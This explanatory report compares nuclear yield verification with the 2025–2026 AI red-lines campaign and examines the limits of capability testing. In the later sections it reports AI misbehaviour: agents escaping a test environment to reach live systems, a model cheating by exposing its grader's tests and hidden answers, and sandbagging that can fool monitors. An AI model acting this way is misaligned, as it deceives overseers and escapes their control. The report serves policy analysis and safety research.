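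The governments knew that they could not hit or measure a yield exactly, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange geological data on their test sites and the true yields of past explosions at each, so that the other side could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was to take place only after ratification, and the United States did not ratify. Critics opposed ratification because they did not trust the yield estimates, even though ratification would have provided the data to improve them.

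Both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out pressure waves that pass deep through the Earth. A seismologist on another continent measures how far the ground moves, takes the logarithm, and corrects for distance. The result is the explosion's magnitude, *m*. To turn this into a yield *Y* in kilotons, the seismologist uses a formula of the form

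*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*,

where the logarithm is to base 10, and *a* and *b* depend on the rock at the test site and beneath it. They have to come from explosions of known yield. American seismologists had plenty of these from Nevada, but none from the main Soviet site for large tests, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

The two places are very different. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave's energy, whereas the old, cold rock under the Kazakh site transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. One published pair of formulas puts *a* at 3.92 and *b* at 0.81 for Nevada, and *a* at 4.45 and *b* at 0.75 for Kazakhstan. For an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, whose logarithm is about 2.18, they give

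Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 × 2.18 = 5.68

Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh signal would get log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81, or about 2.67, which gives a yield of roughly 460 kilotons. A legal test would therefore appear to be about three times over the 150-kiloton limit.

American agencies knew this and corrected for it, so the argument was about the size of the correction. Small differences mattered because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 from the Kazakh magnitude, instead of the full 0.4, would still estimate the same legal test at about 260 kilotons.

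This kind of error, a bias, shifts every estimate in the same direction, so measuring more tests does not remove it. Individual estimates also vary at random. The US government described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. If this means that 95 estimates in 100 fall between half and twice the true yield, a 120-kiloton test would appear to exceed 150 kilotons about one time in four. A country that ran a dozen such tests would appear to have broken the limit in about three of them, despite complying in all twelve.

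### The charge of cheating

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. It acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous but repeated the charge in later years and cited the difficulty of verification as a reason not to seek ratification.

Many seismologists disagreed. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey had argued in 1982 that, with a proper correction for geology, the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, reviewed the whole pattern of tests. The estimates clustered as one would expect if the Soviet Union tested only up to some ceiling,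 whereas they should have spread well beyond the limit if it had been ignoring it. The office concluded that this ceiling was consistent with 150 kilotons.

The Soviet government probably kept to the agreed limit throughout, even without a ratified treaty to bind it, but was still accused of exceeding it. As far as anyone can tell, the measurement problem did not lead to cheating, but it gave officials who already distrusted Moscow a number to cite. Scientists who thought these officials were wrong could not prove it without data that only Moscow had.

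### Two explosions in 1988

The Reagan administration wanted a method that did not depend on distant seismic stations. Its preferred technique, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the yield can be calculated from the speed. The administration said this was accurate to within 30 per cent. With that error, a 120-kiloton test would appear to exceed 150 kilotons only about one time in 20. The drawback is that foreign technicians must bring their equipment within metres of another country's nuclear device.

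In December 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to try measuring each other's nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each explosion had a planned yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. At each site both the hosts and the visitors took cable measurements, and seismic stations in both countries recorded the waves.

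The Joint Verification Experiment, as the governments called it, showed that each side could let the other's technicians near a nuclear test without revealing the weapon's design. It also gave seismologists an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield the Americans had measured themselves, so they could check the value of *a* for Kazakhstan against a known case. Some seismologists thought this made the cable largely unnecessary, since a calibrated seismic network could do nearly as well from outside.

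The negotiators kept both methods. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol in June 1990 that allowed each side to use cables to measure any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to record it at seismic stations inside the other country. Each side could send inspectors to examine the rock for tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 98 votes to 0, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it. By then few tests remained to measure, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last in October and the United States stopped testing two years later.

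## The 2025 calls for AI red lines and how governments responded

On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a United Nations meeting in New York. The campaigners wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". That gave governments 15 months, whereas they had taken about 35 years to settle on 2°C, and the 150-kiloton limit took 16 years to enter into force.

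Three organisations led the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The heads of state and ministers the campaign lists as supporters had all left office, so none of them could commit a government.

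The campaign set a date for an agreement but does not endorse any specific red line, whereas climate policy started with a number. The campaign's organisers want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together. Leaving the lines undefined made the text easier to sign, because someone who fears autonomous weapons and someone who fears self-improving software can both support it. But it also means the signatories have not converged on any line.

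### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The campaign's website gives ten examples of possible red lines and sorts them into uses (what people may do with AI) and behaviours. The table's right-hand column shows what each example, as worded, would limit.

| Example of a prohibition | Campaign's heading | What the wording limits |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons | Use | Use |
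| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Use |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | Use |
| Systems that pose as human without saying so | Use | Use and behaviour |
| Generating child sexual abuse material; manipulating minors | Use | Use |
| Superhuman persuasion aimed at large populations | Use | Capability and use |
| Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Capability and release |
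| Deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Mostly capability |
| Systems capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without authorization | Behaviour | Capability |
| Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them | Behaviour | A property of the system, whatever it does |

Most of the lines listed as behaviours are therefore at least partly capability lines. The distinction between an act and an ability matters most for self-replication. A system that could copy itself but never did would comply with a ban on the act, but would still break the line as worded. Investigators can look for an act in computer logs, but they can only establish an ability by testing for it, and the testers have to decide how much access and help to give the system.

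A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses "behaviour" more narrowly, for actions a system must never take even when a user asks for them. The same concern can then produce two different lines. For surveillance, a use line would forbid the police to monitor public spaces with AI, and a behaviour line would require the system to refuse to do so.

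The post recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area case by case. It says self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking", which it tentatively defines as any action that leaves a system with substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. A rule against such actions might prohibit an assistant from installing a useful program. The post also says that the developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems would not cross a given line.

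### A forerunner in Beijing and a single prohibition

The campaign builds on a statement that Chinese and Western scientists, among them Bengio and Yao, signed in Beijing in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should take actions that unduly increase its own power. Nor should any system help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously, or mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

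The "no AI system should" wording resembles Schelling's "no gas", but words such as "unduly" and "substantially" still require judgments of degree. Even so, the Beijing scientists committed to specific lines, which the much larger group behind the Global Call did not do 18 months later.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-line statement. The signatories, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A single prohibition is easier to remember than a list and leaves less to trade away in negotiation. But nobody can identify the training run at which an ordinary model becomes a superintelligence, so governments would need an earlier marker to enforce the prohibition. On 30 November 2026,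 OpenAI's leaders proposed a series of limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each one, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* That approach requires somebody to choose and measure several levels of intelligence.

### Six domains, or seven, or eight

The Global Call's organisers answer doubts about agreement by pointing to six workshops, which they convened in five countries within six months. They report that the same six domains of risk "surfaced independently" in every one:

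- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The second workshop, held in London in December 2025, is the best documented. It was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law, and brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists seven domains from that session, or eight in its annex, where children's safety has its own entry. The list includes all six of the campaign's domains, as well as AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The number of shared domains therefore depends partly on how the organisers grouped and selected them.

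"Independently" also overstates the case, because The Future Society helped launch the Global Call and then ran the London session, which explicitly built on it. The Call had warned of engineered pandemics, the manipulation of people including children, and loss of human control, so participants who had read it had already seen part of the list. Representatives from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO attended the workshops, as did researchers from AI companies. The campaign's list of official participants does not include the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading systems.

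Even if the groups had chosen the same domains independently, they would not have agreed on where to draw the line in each. On CBRN weapons, the London participants discussed forbidding AI systems to give answers that could help someone build one. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to substantially increase anyone's ability to design such weapons. A model that could produce such answers but refuses to would satisfy the rule discussed in London. Whether it satisfied the Beijing rule would depend on how easily a determined user could get past the refusal.

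Several London participants wanted to base the CBRN line on the existing conventions against chemical and biological weapons, which would give negotiators a precedent. There was less precedent for a limit on self-improvement. Participants objected that any such limit would be arbitrary, because the process is continuous and companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems.

A limit can be arbitrary and still work, as speed limits and warhead ceilings show. But those limits have units, and there is no accepted unit for how much an AI system contributes to its successor. The London participants also discussed banning systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) while in operation. This would be a complete ban rather than a limit on degree, but it would still allow a model to write the code for the next one.

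The Future Society reports that none of the red lines had full consensus, but that there was strong consensus on independent testing of models before release. Many participants warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without a way to verify compliance. Participants also broadly agreed that working step by step through existing coalitions, procurement rules and national laws was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty.

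### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Diplomats negotiating AI red lines could start from any prohibitions that national laws already share. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for such overlap in the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. They chose only jurisdictions that host no developer at the frontier of capability, which excluded the United States and China. Their sample includes the European Union, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

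The researchers sorted provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

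Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. Legislators are used to regulating conduct, and police or courts can usually deal with it after the fact. Enforcing a capability prohibition requires testing the model before anyone misuses it, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample had the power to act on what they found. Negotiators therefore have more national precedents for red lines on use than for red lines on capabilities.

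The paper is a working draft, and one of its five authors belongs to The Future Society. The researchers left out defence and national security, so their count misses any rules on nuclear launch or autonomous weapons. Even with these limits, the findings do not reflect especially well on the campaign. The researchers conclude that countries can close many of the gaps at home before any international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

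### The campaign's calendar

The organisers had proposed steps for meeting their deadline. A group of willing countries would take the idea to the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could publish a brief on clear, verifiable red lines. Governments could endorse a first set at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva could refine them in July. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would welcome the red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of ministers would start negotiating a treaty.

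The campaign held a workshop in Delhi during the February summit, but its own account of the year mentions no red line that governments endorsed there. Of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain that month, only 35 signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles. The United States and China declined. According to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*, which carried a Reuters report, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer text in 2024, and an adviser to the process said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

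UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI before. A first meeting that large can give more countries a say, but it is a difficult place to settle technical definitions.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned in March that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. A small crisis came in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), the UN scientific panel called this an early warning of one way humans could lose control. Diplomacy then sped up, but it mostly produced agreements on testing and reporting.

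### Türk's red lines and the leaders' thresholds

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he said (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also suggested that an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

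Türk judged whether a system was too powerful by its behaviour. This is practical because people can recognise an escape without measuring the system's capability, but they learn that it is too powerful only after it has escaped. By that standard, OpenAI's agents had crossed the line two months before Türk proposed it, and the governments he was addressing had not agreed on what should happen when a system crossed it.

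Two weeks later, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross specified capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not specify any thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Under this proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, which is much easier for a government to accept than a prohibition but would require the same measurements.

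France and Britain did sign a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with seven other states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains commitments to

- build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format
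- share information about serious incidents
- give whistleblowers confidential channels.

It prohibits nothing, and the closest it comes to one of the campaign's examples is a promise by developers to implement mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. A company can keep that promise and still build a system that might one day evade the mechanism, which the campaign's example would forbid. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States is not among the signatories.

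The campaigners argue that determined middle powers can produce binding rules without the largest states, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But countries that joined the mine ban gave up their own mines, while most countries willing to sign an AI treaty have no frontier developer to restrain. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic imperative, and that other countries should focus on how people deploy AI.

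Middle powers can still use access to their customers as leverage. Emmanuel Macron said later in November that accepting the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. If enough large markets imposed the condition, an American or Chinese company might comply even if its government signed nothing. By Macron's count, 18 leaders had backed the Paris text by then, but he had no commitment from them to close their markets.

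### Washington and Beijing

On 24 September 2025, two days after the campaign's launch, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The campaign's website lists Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his government's position.

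One of several objections from American officials and their allies is that binding limits would weaken American companies while China advances under different rules. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article in favour of UN rules, acknowledges this fear and argues that it strengthens the case for standards with international verification. That is a reasonable answer to someone who worries only about Chinese cheating, but it would not satisfy Kratsios, who objects to international bodies having authority over AI. Verification would probably give them more of it.

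The article also reports that an executive order of June 2026 rejected "overly burdensome regulation". In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, argues against a single domestic licensing body. He writes that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one body to handle, and that such a body would be "too deep a concentration of power". He supports some rules, and wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

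A short list of prohibitions avoids part of Ball's objection, because anything not on the list would need no licence. But if the list includes capability lines, some institution still has to examine each powerful model and decide whether it may exist, which would be quite close to the licensing body he opposes. Lines on use, such as a ban on giving AI systems authority over nuclear launch, do not require such a body.

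In late September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called the latter simply an AI dialogue. The channel could help the two governments avoid misreading an accident as an attack, and it might eventually become a place to discuss limits.

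Four days later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these measures limits what an AI system may do or how capable it may be. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

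The United States and China had agreed on one red line before the campaign began. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The campaign also cites UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. All 193 UNESCO members adopted it, although the United States was not a member at the time. Both agreements restrict how AI is used, and neither came with inspections or penalties.

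### Bridgetown

Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. At the closing press conference he described the request more modestly, as a call for states to "begin discussions" on one. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he wanted compatible national approaches and did not propose a single model for every country.

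The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly about investment. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it as an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of computer chips. A government with little computing power and no way to test a model in its own languages may find such help more urgent than a limit on superintelligence, and a negotiator who wants its support for red lines will probably have to offer some.

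Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to joining the proposed framework. It also noted that governments had recently extended their talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's six domains, to 2028.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines" for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He repeated that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone, and called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. By the end of November, no group of governments had publicly announced a new red line or opened treaty negotiations of the kind the campaign had proposed. A framework that met Guterres's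 timetable would arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and he was due to leave office in December.

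## Whether tests can show that an AI model has crossed a capability line

Governments can enforce a capability line only by testing models, but researchers who test the same model can get very different results. Seismologists who argued about Soviet nuclear tests at least shared a unit, the kiloton, whereas AI testers have no unit of dangerous capability and have to construct one for each danger.

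### From a feared harm to a cut-off

Turning a feared harm into a measurable line takes five steps. The table shows them for one common fear, that a beginner will make a dangerous virus with an AI model's help.

| Step | Example | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A beginner makes a dangerous virus | Which scenarios are plausible enough to test |
| Capability | Guiding a beginner through laboratory work | Which ability the beginner lacks most |
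| Test tasks | Written questions about failed experiments, or weeks at a real bench | How closely a safe test has to resemble the real thing |
| Score | Share of questions answered correctly, or share of beginners who finish | Which tools, prompts and number of attempts to allow |
| Cut-off | Beginners succeed twice as often as with the internet alone | How much extra risk is acceptable |

Choosing the scenario, capability and cut-off means guessing where serious harm begins, which introduces location uncertainty. Choosing and scoring the tasks adds measurement uncertainty.

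Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each, and combining them, as American analysts did for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this method fits AI poorly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor may fail, but that is harder for a general-purpose model, which works in open-ended settings, makes mistakes that can look like correct answers, and reaches its answers in ways nobody can fully trace. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should use "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are.

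Small disagreements also multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires five events in a row, and one expert thinks each of them twice as likely as another expert does. Their estimates of the overall probability then differ by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

Some researchers therefore prefer to estimate risk as a broad band, with the assumptions written down, rather than as a single probability. A red line still needs a cut-off somewhere in that band.

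### Measuring ability in hours

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has developed one of the few scales that apply to models of very different strength. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

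METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The curve has roughly the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

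A limit set in hours must also specify a success rate. If *b* were 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time on six-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. An engineer who wants to leave a model unsupervised would care about the 99 per cent horizon, while a 50 per cent success rate may be enough for a hacker who can keep trying.

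The curve also hides a lot of variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Long tasks are expensive to build and to try out on people, so METR has few. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. The estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on those 31. METR had earlier estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says it has no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that horizons differ between kinds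 of work by orders of magnitude.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By early September it had added no newer model.

### A limit of 24 hours

Suppose governments had agreed that no company may release a model with a time horizon above 24 hours, a simple number that negotiators could plausibly settle on. METR's measurement cannot show whether Mythos Preview is over that limit, because the interval runs from about a third of the limit to more than twice the limit. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its centre is at about 22 hours and the chance that the model is over the limit is roughly 40 per cent. Even that figure overstates the test's precision, because the limit is above 16 hours, the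 longest time horizon that METR considers measurable.

The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans about 2.7 doublings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems, estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, 2.7 doublings take almost two years, and at twice that rate about 11 months. Two governments could therefore interpret the same result in good faith and disagree by a year or more about when a company should have stopped.

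More long tasks would narrow the interval, but they would not stop a model from cheating. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

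| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. If the limit were 24 hours, the usual rule would put the model's best estimate below it, and the other two rules would put the estimate well above it.

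Counting an attempt as a failure when the model steals the answer seems fair, because the model has not shown that it can do the work. But it might have been able to do the work honestly, and excluding the attempt avoids assuming that it could not. Excluding such attempts also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. Counting them as successes makes little sense as a measure of programming skill, though someone worried about AI systems escaping human control might find the cheating more alarming than programming skill.

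METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a sensible way to reach a judgment, but a government that disliked the result could easily reject it because METR inferred the model's capabilities from evidence that OpenAI had chosen to provide.

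### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

An AI model on its own only produces output. To play a game or repair a program, it needs software that carries out its commands and controls what information it retains. Testers call this software a harness or scaffold, and the choice of harness can affect test results as much as the choice of model.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. They score higher if they use fewer moves. The foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own memory features.

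With the standard software, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other version kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. Astra's best score cost about $19,000 with this version, compared with $26,000 with the standard software. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this version, 34 points above its best result with the standard software.

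Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses its standard software to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and uses the alternative to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. But if a treaty set the line at 80 per cent, Astra would be under it in one test and over it in the other. Adding more games would not help much, because the gap comes from the set-up and has little to do with chance.

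OpenAI had already objected to the standard software. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that enabling two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its main point.

Negotiators could specify one version of the software in the agreement as a counting rule, much as New START counted every bomber as one warhead. Two laboratories would then get similar scores for the same model. Without such a rule, people readily compare scores obtained with different software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard software. But even with a rule,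 a criminal who stole a model would use whatever software worked best, so the official score could greatly understate the ability that people feared.

### Reasons to distrust a low score

The software around a model also affects test results in other fields. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on the software around one leading model raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best version of the software also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the text-processing budget an ordinary version needed. AISI says it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them and does not give them as much computing power as it could.

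A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers train models on text that includes material about AI testing, and models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. If a model performs worse whenever it recognises a test of dangerous abilities, better software will not reveal what it can do.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether tests can show that a model has crossed a capability line. Models can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when researchers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found no models that reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models recognized that they were being tested and acted differently. The search would also have missed any model that sandbagged without saying so in its reasoning. AISI's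 detection methods were less accurate on a harder task, partly because its monitors sometimes mistook genuine errors for deliberate ones.

METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning at length about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because a developer that catches obvious cheating would probably catch worse behaviour too. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model could have learned to avoid detection. An inspector could then no longer rely on a clean test result.

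### Novices in a laboratory

High scores can mislead as well. AISI reports that by 2025 the best models did almost 90 per cent better than human experts on written questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. People without expertise who used such models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. Governments that had based a line on these tests might reasonably have concluded that models had crossed it.

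Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage holds in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no procedures.

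The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but even that difference could have been due to chance.

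Participants with AI models tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

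The cut-off in the table of steps is that beginners succeed twice as often as with the internet alone. The trial's interval includes a slight disadvantage from using AI, no effect, and more than a doubling. The trial had too few successes to distinguish a model on one side of the line from a model on the other. By the usual calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as in this trial, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

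Some of the problems were specific to laboratory work. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for another task they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access to AI models came to think the models helped them less, while people without access increasingly thought the models would have helped.

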